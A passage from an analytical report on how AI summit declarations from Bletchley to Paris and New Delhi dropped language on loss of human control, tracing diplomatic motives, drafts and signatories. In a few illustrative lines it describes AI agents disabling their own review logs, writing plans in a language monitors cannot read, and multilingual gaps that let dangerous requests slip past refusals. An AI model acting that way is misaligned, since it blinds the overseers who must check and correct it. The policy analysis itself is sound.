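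The organisers were open about their economic aims. *Is the all-action Paris AI summit more about France* (Hersey, 2025) quotes Claire Vernet-Garnier, an adviser to Macron, as saying "we're not theorizing about AI" and that businesses needed to adopt it. On the eve of the summit, Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI. Pouget had warned the previous July that France would have to convince other countries that its worry about concentrated power was genuine and not a defence of its own companies.

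The evidence does not show whether France left out loss of control on principle or out of commercial interest, and both favoured leaving it out. The principled case is incomplete, because it is an argument against expensive rules and a declaration creates no rules. France could have named both loss of control and the concentration of power, as the ministers in Seoul had included AI evading oversight alongside innovation and inclusion.

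A French official might reply that wording agreed at one summit becomes rules after the next. Pouget gives this some support, tracing the companies' voluntary commitments and the national safety institutes back to the way Bletchley framed the problem. On that view, a government that disliked where the policy was heading had good reason to object to the wording too.

The claim that present harms deserved the space is harder to defend given what happened in Paris, where leaving out loss of control made room mostly for investment and access. After the summit, Bouverot spoke about AI's danger to children's self-esteem and mental health in Context's *Q&A*. But Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of current harms at the summit was also "notably muted", and the drafters had been weakening their passages on human rights and jobs.

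### The change of government in Washington

US Vice President JD Vance spoke at the summit on 11 February 2025, the day the statement came out. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He had come to talk about "AI opportunity". He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard";
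- excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off;
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship;
- AI should create jobs for American workers.

The Spectator's *Read*, another transcript, picks out his remark that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance's examples of bad regulation were the EU's laws on online content and personal data, neither of which was written to keep people in control of AI systems. This fits Kraus's observation that some Republicans see "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Vance may have been rejecting rules on misinformation and diversity at least as much as warnings about AI systems escaping control.

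*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, credited Vance's speech with changing the global debate. The speech cannot be why the Paris Statement left out loss of control, because the draft of 30 January already had no control language. Vance repeated part of the French commission's argument when he said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He welcomed the "deregulatory flavor" of the conference, whose choice of subjects was already close to what he wanted.

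A better version of this explanation rests on the timing of the US election rather than on the speech. Donald Trump won the presidency on 5 November 2024, and the French foreign ministry's note listing the risks for the summit, which omits loss of control, is dated three weeks later. The organisers could therefore have dropped the subject in the hope of keeping the United States involved.

| Date | France and the summit | Washington |
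|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | France argues against binding EU rules for general-purpose models | The Biden administration supports the Bletchley Declaration |
| March 2024 | The French AI commission plays down frontier risks | |
| July 2024 | Bouverot explains why "action" has replaced "safety" | The election is four months away |
| 5 November 2024 | | Trump wins |
| 26 November 2024 | The French note on risks omits loss of control | |
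| 20 January 2025 | | Trump takes office |
| 30 January 2025 | The draft statement contains no control language | |
| 10 February 2025 | The summit opens | The press reports US conditions for the text |
| 11 February 2025 | The summit publishes the statement | Vance speaks, and the US does not sign |

France had changed course at least eight months before the American election. When Bouverot explained the new name in July, she said nobody knew what the result would be. Kraus, who considers the Trump administration the main cause of the wider retreat from AI safety, accepts that it cannot explain France's change of position.

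Bouverot faced a similar suspicion in parliament. Michel Guiniot, a member of the far-right National Rally, noticed that one of the summit's round tables was about "efficient" AI governance, shortly after Trump had put Elon Musk in charge of government efficiency. She answered that the organisers had chosen the titles well over two weeks earlier and had no political reason for the wording, according to the Assemblée nationale. Her answer was about the programme, not the declaration, but it supports the impression that planning was well advanced before Trump took office.

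There is one report of direct American pressure. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the first day of the summit that the US had stipulated that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations. Researchers think loss of control is the main way AI could threaten humanity's survival, so a ban on mentioning existential risk might well have covered it.

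However, the published statement has "the Planet" in its title, and its signatories welcome an observatory on AI's energy use and commit to a scientific panel under the UN. The hosts therefore ignored two of the three conditions. The January draft already met the third, because it did not mention existential risk. American officials could have made the demand in the ten days between Trump's inauguration and that draft, but it would be strange for the French to give way immediately on one point and not at all on the other two.

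The US refusal to sign also suggests that France did not write the statement mainly to please Trump. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These accounts are second-hand, but they match the administration's known views. A host writing mainly to please Trump would hardly have called the text a statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI. If leaving out loss of control was a concession to Washington, it did not persuade the US to sign. A year later, the US did endorse the New Delhi text, which also lacks loss-of-control language.

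The change in Washington probably had more influence on the governments that might have wanted the subject restored. Pouget writes that Bletchley's focus on frontier risks had "strong U.S. support", but the officials who gave it had now left office. A government that wanted a sentence on control in January 2025 would have had to press the hosts to add something they considered unproven, without American help and with a fair chance of an American objection. Kraus suggests that leaders anxious to calm relations with Trump may be reluctant to push AI policies he dislikes. No negotiator has confirmed that this affected the Paris text, but it would help explain why 22 Bletchley signatories accepted a document without the phrase they had endorsed in 2023.

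Many governments were also changing their own priorities. Mark Scott's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (DFRLab, 2025) describes a shift towards competition shared by Washington, Brussels and Paris. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced 50 billion euros of public money for AI. Macron promised that Europe would "simplify" its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". The EU's own AI Act covers the risk of losing control of powerful models, so European governments could have proposed wording from it.

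### About 100 countries

More governments took part in Paris than at Bletchley or in Seoul, so more of them could object to any given sentence. Many of the newcomers also had less reason to care about loss of control. Pouget thought that many countries' biggest worry about AI was missing out on its opportunities. Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that countries without a testing institute did not even understand what the institutes were doing. A government with no frontier developers and no specialists in testing their models will probably use its influence to get access to computers before it uses any to address runaway agents.

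Bouverot later took a similar view of global agreement in general. The American Bazaar reports that she thinks it is unrealistic to expect unanimity from more than 200 countries and prefers voluntary "coalitions of the willing".

The earlier summits are evidence against this explanation. China, India, Brazil and Kenya all accepted "issues of control" at Bletchley, and India and Kenya then accepted much more specific wording in Seoul. These governments have very different political systems and levels of wealth, and two of them have little frontier AI of their own. The UK had chosen its guests, and agreement among 28 invited countries does not guarantee agreement among 58. But the larger number of countries could only have been the cause if at least one newcomer objected or the hosts expected an objection, and there is no record of either.

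The difficulty of reaching agreement also does not explain which subjects stayed in the text. The final version refers to gender equality, linguistic diversity, the environment and the UN, though the hosts knew by the end that Washington did not welcome these themes. If they had been removing whatever might keep a country from signing, they should have removed those references. They kept them, and the United States did not sign. The large number of participants explains the statement's vagueness well but does little to explain why it omits loss of control.

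France could have followed Bouverot's preference for coalitions and invited a smaller group to sign a statement on loss of control. The UK had done something similar at Bletchley, where only some of the participants supported the statement on safety testing. Before the Paris summit, Bouverot promised members of parliament two concrete initiatives, a foundation for AI in the public interest and a coalition for sustainable AI. The hosts did not wait for 100 countries to agree on either initiative, and neither concerned loss of control.

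### The International AI Safety Report in Paris

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out at the end of January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit. Ninety-six experts worked on it, again led by Yoshua Bengio. Governments had commissioned the report, so a diplomat could reasonably argue that the Paris Statement did not have to cover the same topics. A short political text is also poorly suited to settling a scientific dispute. Bouverot said before the summit that she wanted to work from "the level of scientific consensus".

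The final report's conclusions on loss of control had barely changed since the interim version. Scientists still broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause it but disagreed about whether later ones could. The experts did see modest progress towards the abilities a system would need, such as operating a computer by itself and finding ways to evade oversight.

This partly supports Bouverot, but it does not justify leaving the subject out. The ministers in Seoul faced the same disagreement and responded by hedging their wording. They also noted the interim report and described the risk in the same statement, so they evidently saw no need to choose between the two.

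The Paris signatories did not mention the scientific report, as they presumably would have if they were dividing the work between it and the political text. The report also could not replace a declaration. Its experts could tell governments what the evidence was, but they made no policy recommendations, and only governments could say whether they regarded the risk as serious and what they intended to do about it.

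The summit's handling of the report is further evidence against a deliberate division of labour. On the opening day, Hersey expected the summit to include a presentation of the report and an update on the companies' safety commitments. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the report was discussed in a "back room". Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks hurriedly booked hotels around Paris. Campos and Touzet say the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish those frameworks in time for Paris.

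That was a change from Bouverot's plans in July 2024, when she ruled out new voluntary commitments but said the organisers should "take stock of what has been agreed". According to CSIS, many companies had done what they promised, but none presented its framework at the summit, preferring to show off new products. Loss of human control was discussed a lot in Paris that week, but very little in the main hall. Some of the roughly 100 side events dealt specifically with it, and Bengio seemed to attend all of those.

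### Why the UK did not sign

The UK government's stated reasons for refusing to sign in Paris do not suggest that it was protesting the omission of loss of control, which it had put on the international agenda in 2023. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said that the UK agreed with much of the text but thought that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and that the signatories had not sufficiently addressed "harder questions around national security".

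The first complaint is about which institutions should govern AI and what each should do. A statement could be clear about that without mentioning loss of control, and the Bletchley Declaration mentions loss of control but is vague about institutions.

The second is more ambiguous, because a system that nobody can stop could threaten national security. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, as saying that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Campos and Touzet therefore suggest that the refusal could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley.

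But "national security" also covers misuse by hackers, terrorists and hostile states, which the Paris Statement left out too. If the government had wanted to object to the omission of loss of control, it could have used a phrase from the declaration its predecessor had drafted. Kyle was willing to use such language, but the spokesperson did not. The UK also later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains no control language either. Kyle's remark is good evidence that the government took the risk seriously, but it does not explain the decision in Paris.

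Many people suspected that the UK was following the United States. Downing Street denied it, telling reporters, "This isn't about the US". The decision at least came before Vance's speech, since UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* cites a Politico report from the previous day that the UK would not sign. The trade association UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners, which suggests that at least some British businesses saw an advantage in not signing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI's effects on society, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with.

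### Critics and defenders of the wider agenda

Critics of the Paris outcome wanted different things. Andrea Miotti, head of ControlAI, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, complained before the summit that France was turning a meeting about safety into "a French industry fair". According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which had called in 2023 for a pause in giant AI experiments, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was vague and unambitious. Its president, Max Tegmark, told the Guardian in an interview reproduced in e-mc2.gr's *'Engine of inequality': delegates discuss AI's global impact at Paris summit* that "asteroid denial is back in full swing". He was comparing governments with the politicians in the film *Don't Look Up*, who ignore an approaching comet.

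Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He had written that AI systems might be better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks as early as 2026, and almost certainly by 2030. Anyone who believed that would see a year without progress on control as a serious loss. But the French commission would have heard the warning as coming from an established American developer that could afford the rules it was asking for. Anthropic could gain from the warning and still be right.

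The Ada Lovelace Institute made a broader criticism, telling UKTN that the declaration was "not strong enough", lacked the safety commitments of earlier summits and gave no way to hold technology companies responsible for harm. It also warned against paying "extortionate rent to a few large companies" for access to AI. France had much the same worry about concentrated power, so the institute was partly objecting that France had failed to meet its own standard.

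On the other side, Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, whose web address includes the words "good riddance", traces control language in diplomacy to the 2023 open letters about human extinction. It says politicians were embarrassed to endorse these "science-fiction fears" but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety", a term flexible enough to suit them. If that is right, the Paris organisers left out loss of control because they had stopped pretending to take those fears seriously.

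The account fits Bletchley better than Seoul. Bletchley's phrase "issues of control" is vague enough for almost anyone to accept, but it is hard to see why a minister who only wanted to avoid embarrassment would have agreed to Seoul's sentence about autonomous replication.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made the more practical objection that much of the talk about existential harm "doesn't translate to what policy makers can specifically do now". This was partly true in early 2025, when governments had no agreed test or limit for loss of control. But in Seoul they had set themselves two specific tasks, gathering more data and proposing thresholds of severe risk, and in Paris they did not say that they had tried these and found them impossible.

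The underlying disagreement is about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Bouverot wanted to start from scientific consensus. Bengio argued that the possible harm from losing control was so severe that governments should take precautions without waiting for consensus, as they have done with the environment and human cloning. He also said he cared about spreading the benefits of AI and admired the organisers' commitment to it, so he was not asking them to give up the wider agenda.

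Some critics came to agree with France that a very large summit may be the wrong place for this subject. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against steering the next summit back to Bletchley's goals. He thought that combining extreme risk with economic growth, inclusion and present harms would produce weak results on all of them. He also thought the Trump administration would more easily accept a separate process focused narrowly on the most advanced models. Campos and Touzet preferred to keep the summits and divide them into two tracks, one for frontier risks and one for the public benefits of AI.

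Campos and Touzet also pointed to a precedent that favours the French approach. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, during the Cold War, scientists from rival governments met to share knowledge about civilian nuclear power. According to Campos and Touzet, this drew attention to nuclear safety and helped create an international forum for dealing with it. A meeting about benefits can therefore lead to cooperation on risks, provided that people who understand the risks attend.

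## The New Delhi Declaration, February 2026

The governments that met in New Delhi a year after Paris did not restore the language on loss of control, and they dropped most of what the Paris Statement still contained about danger. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "risk", whereas the Paris Statement included a commitment to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity.

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs has a preamble, a short section on each of the summit's seven pillars, or "Chakras", and a conclusion. Six pillars concern access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. A warning about loss of control would most naturally have gone in the remaining one, "Secure and Trusted AI".

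### Words that do not occur

The words "control", "oversight", "alignment", "risk" and "safety" do not appear in any form in the body of the declaration. "Misuse", "harm", "frontier" and "human rights" are also missing. The declaration never names Bletchley, Seoul or Paris, and refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". It names no risk, and so gives no cause or severity for one.

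Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted the references to "AI safety" in the summit texts and found 15 in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, 6 in the Paris Statement and none in the New Delhi Declaration. Their count appears in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre.

Several writers have nevertheless described content that is not in the declaration. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, wrote that it "struck a cautious tone on AI safety risks", citing misinformation, surveillance and new pathogens as examples, none of which appear in the text. Fortune listed "ethical safeguards and transparency" among the declaration's ambitions, and Singh and colleagues described it as centred on "inclusive, and ethical AI governance", but the words "ethical", "safeguards", "transparency",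 "inclusive" and "governance" do not appear either. These writers probably relied on what was said at the summit, or on what they expected such a text to contain.

### "Secure and Trusted AI"

This section has three sentences and about 100 words. In the first, the signatories call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". On this account, security matters because people will not use AI they distrust. That is a sensible reason, but people can trust a system they would be unable to stop.

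In the second sentence, they recognise the importance of "security in AI systems", industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". At Bletchley, governments had planned "risk-based" policies, but in New Delhi they didn't mention what policy should prevent.

"Security in AI systems" usually means protecting a system from attackers, not preventing loss of control. If a bank lets an AI agent approve small transfers, strong passwords and encryption make it harder for a thief to hijack the agent, but they don't stop the agent from using the access the bank gave it to switch off the log in which staff review its decisions. Nothing in the section suggests that "security" covers this case, though the phrase is broad enough that a government could argue it does. The Bletchley Declaration at least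 used the words "control" and "alignment".

In the third sentence, the signatories recognise the development of a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. According to Singh and colleagues, the summit's working group on this subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an "AI Safety Commons". The declaration changed "Safe and Trusted" to "Secure and Trusted" and, if the commons is the same project, "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons", so the move away from the word "safety" was probably deliberate.

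It is not clear who wanted the change. It would have suited the British and American governments, which had both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025. But Singh and colleagues also write that India did not push for safety to appear in the declaration, so India may have needed no persuading. Their account deserves some weight because Carnegie India advised one of the summit's other working groups.

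### A sentence from Bletchley, rewritten

The New Delhi signatories also note, in the section's second sentence, that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This closely resembles a sentence at the end of the Bletchley Declaration's fourth paragraph, which is about frontier AI.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "we affirm" | "Noting" |
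| What governments should understand better | "these potential risks" | "the potential security aspects" |
| What else they should understand | "actions to address them" | Nothing |
| How pressing it is | "especially urgent" | "remains important" |

Every substitution makes the sentence weaker. "Affirm" is a stronger verb than "note". Aspects, unlike risks, can be good or neutral. The word "these" in the Bletchley sentence also tied it to the misuse and "issues of control" described a few lines earlier. "The potential security aspects" has no such reference, and the signatories do not specify what these are aspects of.

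The declaration drops "actions to address them", which leaves understanding as the only goal, so a government could satisfy the sentence by study alone. Calling the subject important rather than "urgent" also removes the implication that delay is harmful. The word "remains" is the nearest the signatories come to acknowledging that governments had discussed the subject before.

The drafters probably borrowed the sentence from the Bletchley Declaration, which India had signed. Both sentences begin with the same words, and "potential" makes more sense in the older version. People often speak of potential risks, but "potential aspect" is odd, and the adjective looks like a leftover from an edited phrase. However, "deepening our understanding" is a stock diplomatic expression that two drafters could have used independently, so the borrowing is unproven unless someone who worked on the text confirms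 it. The comparison holds either way, since both sentences concern how much attention governments should give to the dangers of AI.

### Voluntary, non-binding and noted

The declaration's wording is weak throughout, including on security. Each of the seven pillars leads to one or more projects, and the signatories label at least one project in every pillar as voluntary.

| Pillar | Project | What the signatories do |
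|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | "recognize the development" |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge | "take note" |
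| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | "take note" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI | "recognize" |
| | Playbook on AI infrastructure | "take note" |

The declaration uses "voluntary" ten times, "take note" six times and "non-binding" three times. A summit declaration creates no legal duties anyway, and in this one the signatories take note of projects that are themselves non-binding. The security pillar uses a slightly stronger verb than most, but the signatories recognise only that the Trusted AI Commons is being developed, without promising to use or fund it.

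According to Singh and colleagues, only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself. More than three times as many signed the declaration, and most of them could do so because taking note of the charter did not require them to support it.

### The drafts

The negotiations were short for the EU. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) is dated 15 January and was on national officials' agenda for 22 January, four weeks before the summit. For the Paris summit, the member states had authorised the Commission to negotiate ten weeks in advance. Delegations received a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration on 10 February, and three days later the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) presented the same text for endorsement.

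The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February is nearly identical to the final declaration. The final version corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", changes a spelling and a comma, and replaces the placeholders with a list of signatories. The wording of the section on secure and trusted AI did not change.

The declaration was due on Friday 20 February and came out on Saturday. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had claimed "huge consensus" on Friday but would not give details of the text. AFP reported the Indian government's explanation that it wanted more signatures. Vaishnaw had more than 70 on Friday and hoped to pass 80. The drafts support this explanation and make a last-minute dispute about the wording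 unlikely.

The February draft is marked "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, but it doesn't seem to be public. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it had a sentence on loss of control. The working group's change of name suggests that an earlier version may well have contained the word "safe", though removing that word would matter much less than removing a sentence on loss of control.

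### Why the United States and the UK signed

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit on 20 February, according to Free Malaysia Today. The next day the United States appeared on the list of signatories.

The declaration is consistent with American opposition to global governance because it does not call for any. It does not mention the United Nations, and the signatories promise in the preamble to respect "national sovereignty". The Americans had reportedly disliked the Paris text for its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The words "multilateral", "diversity", "environment" and "sustainable" do not appear in the New Delhi text, though it contains a paragraph on energy-efficient AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty,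 safety, and scale* (2026) concluded that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

The United States also had a commercial interest in other countries adopting AI. According to Fortune, Kratsios told governments that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology, and that no country could realistically build everything itself. He presented American chips, cloud services and models as the way to achieve that sovereignty. Much of the declaration is about helping every country to adopt AI, so the United States, as the world's largest supplier, had little reason to object. On the same day, the United States and India signed a separate statement promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

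The omission of loss-of-control language may have helped win the American signature, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Kratsios objected to governance, and a sentence recognising that AI systems might evade human oversight would not create an institution or a rule. The Paris declaration had also left the subject out, and the United States still did not sign it.

The European Commission described the same declaration very differently. In *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), published on the day of Kratsios's speech, it presented its endorsement as a step towards "strengthening global AI governance". Since both sides could claim the declaration as support for opposite policies, it probably committed neither of them to much.

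The British signature is harder to explain from the text, because the UK's 2025 objections to the Paris Statement apply more strongly to this one. The UK had complained of too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security. The New Delhi text has nothing on global governance, and it refers to security in AI systems, which is not the same as national security.

Singh and colleagues credit India with finding common ground in "public trust". It was probably at least as important that signing required little of countries. The UK would also have been the only G7 member not to sign, whereas in Paris the United States had declined too. Neither explanation comes from a British official.

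### How many signed

Reported numbers of signatories range from 86 to 92. Most of the differences come from the date of the count and whether it includes the two international organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

| Date | Countries | Organisations | Total | New signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 | |
| By 23 February | 87 | 2 | 89 | Bangladesh |
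| 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| Later | 90 | 2 | 92 | Colombia |

AFP's figure of 86 and the total of 88 in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describe the same list. The Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw as counting 86 countries and two organisations. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) reports a total of 89. The names appear in a copy on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which lists Bangladesh but not the other three latecomers.

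IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91. In the same week, Global Government Forum reported 89 countries and the EU, which is the same list without the UN agency. Singh and colleagues mistook the 92 entries in the official copy for 92 countries, and so counted the two organisations twice.

Twenty-six of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did 25 of the 27 that had accepted Seoul's wording on evading human oversight. Nigeria and Türkiye are the two exceptions in both cases. Russia, which was not at Bletchley, and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel. Getting governments that agree on so little to accept the same text was a diplomatic success for India, but it also suggests that the text commits them to little.

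### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are voluntary promises by AI developers. *The Big Picture* (2026), a report on the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven participants, while Singh and colleagues count thirteen. Of the eleven, seven are international companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket).

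The companies promised to study how people use their systems and to publish anonymous, aggregated findings by the next summit, so that governments can see how AI is affecting jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve the testing of AI systems in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect. According to the Indian technology ministry, quoted by Global Government Forum, they keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods. The Asia Group expects them to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a framework for voluntary disclosures by AI developers.

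Neither promise concerns loss of control, although Fortune described them under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". A transcript of the minister's speech, in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), contains no language about control. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* uses the word "aligned", but the standard is "equity, cultural diversity, and real-world needs", whereas at Bletchley it was human intent. The ministry mentions "mitigating risks" once, referring to the risks of technological change, such as job losses.

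Testing in more languages can still make AI safer. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the commitments. It covers testing whether models help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks. It reports that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may therefore answer it in another language.

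That is a problem of misuse. The same gap could also weaken human oversight, for instance if a company's AI agent writes its plans in Tamil but the company's monitoring software works only in English. None of the descriptions of the commitments connects the gap to oversight.

### The case for access

The Indian government and its supporters thought the earlier summits had focused on the wrong question for most of the world. Singh and colleagues argue that governments had discussed how to build frontier models safely, while poorer countries needed to know how AI could help overstretched hospitals, schools and courts. They say that helping people at "the last mile" is a legitimate purpose for international cooperation in its own right and need not wait until governments have dealt with safety. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, summed up the policy as "AI for All".

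The Global AI Impact Commons is the most practical expression of this idea. It is a public collection of AI projects that have already worked somewhere, with details of the money, staff and technology each one needed. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. Its developers are now piloting it in courts in Africa, where several countries share India's common-law tradition. For judges with a backlog of cases, this may be more useful than a sentence about autonomous replication.

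The Indian case also includes a worry about concentrated power. India produces nearly 20 percent of the world's data but has about 3 percent of its data-centre capacity, according to Singh and colleagues. Speakers at the summit warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power in a few countries and companies, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026). The French organisers had made much the same argument a year earlier.

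That argument is a good one for most of what the declaration contains, but not for leaving out loss of control. A country that imports its AI systems is less able than their developers to inspect or repair them, so it has its own reasons to ask whether they can be stopped. India had accepted the warnings at Bletchley and in Seoul without giving up its interest in development. Vaishnaw also saw no conflict when he opened the summit, where, according to Global Government Forum, he called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and for putting "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI". The text his government published a few days later did not contain the words "risks" or "safety".

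### What the critics said

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, had expected little from the summit. A month before it, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the original vision of a "safety" summit had "diluted over time". Amba Kak, the institute's co-executive director, told AFP after the summit that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American signature showed that the declaration's agenda was "AI-industry approved".

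Her description of the promises is accurate, but the signature is weak evidence about the industry. Cuba, Iran and Russia also signed, and American technology companies presumably had little influence on their decisions.

Amnesty International complained about present uses of AI, such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. It argued that voluntary pledges do not replace enforceable rules against such practices, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). By 2026, people worried about present harms and people worried about loss of control had the same grievance, that the governments had mentioned neither.

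Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people had discussed risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Brookings offers some support for his account, reporting that Yoshua Bengio presented the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi and that several groups held sessions on testing advanced models. The signatories did not mention the report in the declaration.

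Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that governments should build on them to reach binding ones. However, the declaration contains no commitment on loss of control that governments could develop in this way.

### The next summit

Switzerland's theme for the Geneva summit in June 2027, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", does not mention loss of control. A discussion of trust could easily include it, and Swiss members of parliament want the meeting to focus on extreme risks.

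Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland could define what "security" and "trustworthiness" require of AI developers, which the New Delhi signatories left open. They also propose discussing an international institution to audit AI models independently, modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. They see little appetite among the leading AI powers for a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, citing the American position in New Delhi. Those powers might more readily accept an institution that only tested models. If its tests covered a model's tendency to evade oversight, it would produce some of the data that ministers asked for in Seoul.

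So far, the companies' findings on how people use AI are the only results from New Delhi due in time for Geneva. The Paris and New Delhi signatories left the Swiss hosts no unfinished work on loss of control. Ministers in Seoul promised thresholds of severe risk more than two years ago, and there is no new date for them.

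## Whether the wording changed what governments and companies did

The thresholds planned in Seoul are the best test of whether the declarations' wording had any effect, because ministers set a deadline for them. AI companies made a similar promise at the same summit with the same deadline. By the Paris summit, there was no sign that governments had proposed any thresholds, while just over half of the companies had published the safety frameworks they had promised. Loss-of-control language cannot explain the companies' better record, because their promise did not contain any.

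### What the ministers planned

Ministers said in paragraph W3 of the AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement that they planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

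A useful threshold for evasion of oversight would need a test, a limit and a consequence. For example, governments might agree that if a model switches off its own monitoring in more than one of every hundred test runs, its developer must add safeguards before anyone uses the model. An inspector could check whether the developer had complied.

The ministers did little to ensure that anyone produced something like this. They aimed only for proposals that governments would consider, and named no government or institution to write them. Each of the 27 countries could wait for another to begin without breaking its commitment.

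The British government described the plan in stronger terms than W3 does, announcing that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The word "shared" does not appear in W3. The government also called the agreement a first step towards global standards, and gave evasion of human oversight as one of two examples of what the thresholds could cover. W3 names no particular danger, so the announcement is the clearest evidence that at least one of the summit's hosts expected a threshold for loss of control.

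### The work before Paris

The known work on thresholds between May 2024 and February 2025 was mostly preparatory. The OECD surveyed experts and held a public consultation. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, it ran a two-hour session with AISI at an engineering school in Palaiseau. The programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cites the ministers' ambition in Seoul as part of the background. The speakers came from the EU's AI Office, Google DeepMind, Meta and the OECD's nuclear agency, among others. The chair of the summit's own working group on safety gave one of the introductions, so the French organisers had not completely excluded the subject.

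AISI and the OECD published an account of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Participants compared AI with aviation, where American regulators say a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Several thought it would be hard to set a similar number for AI, because there is little data on past accidents and people use the same model for many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

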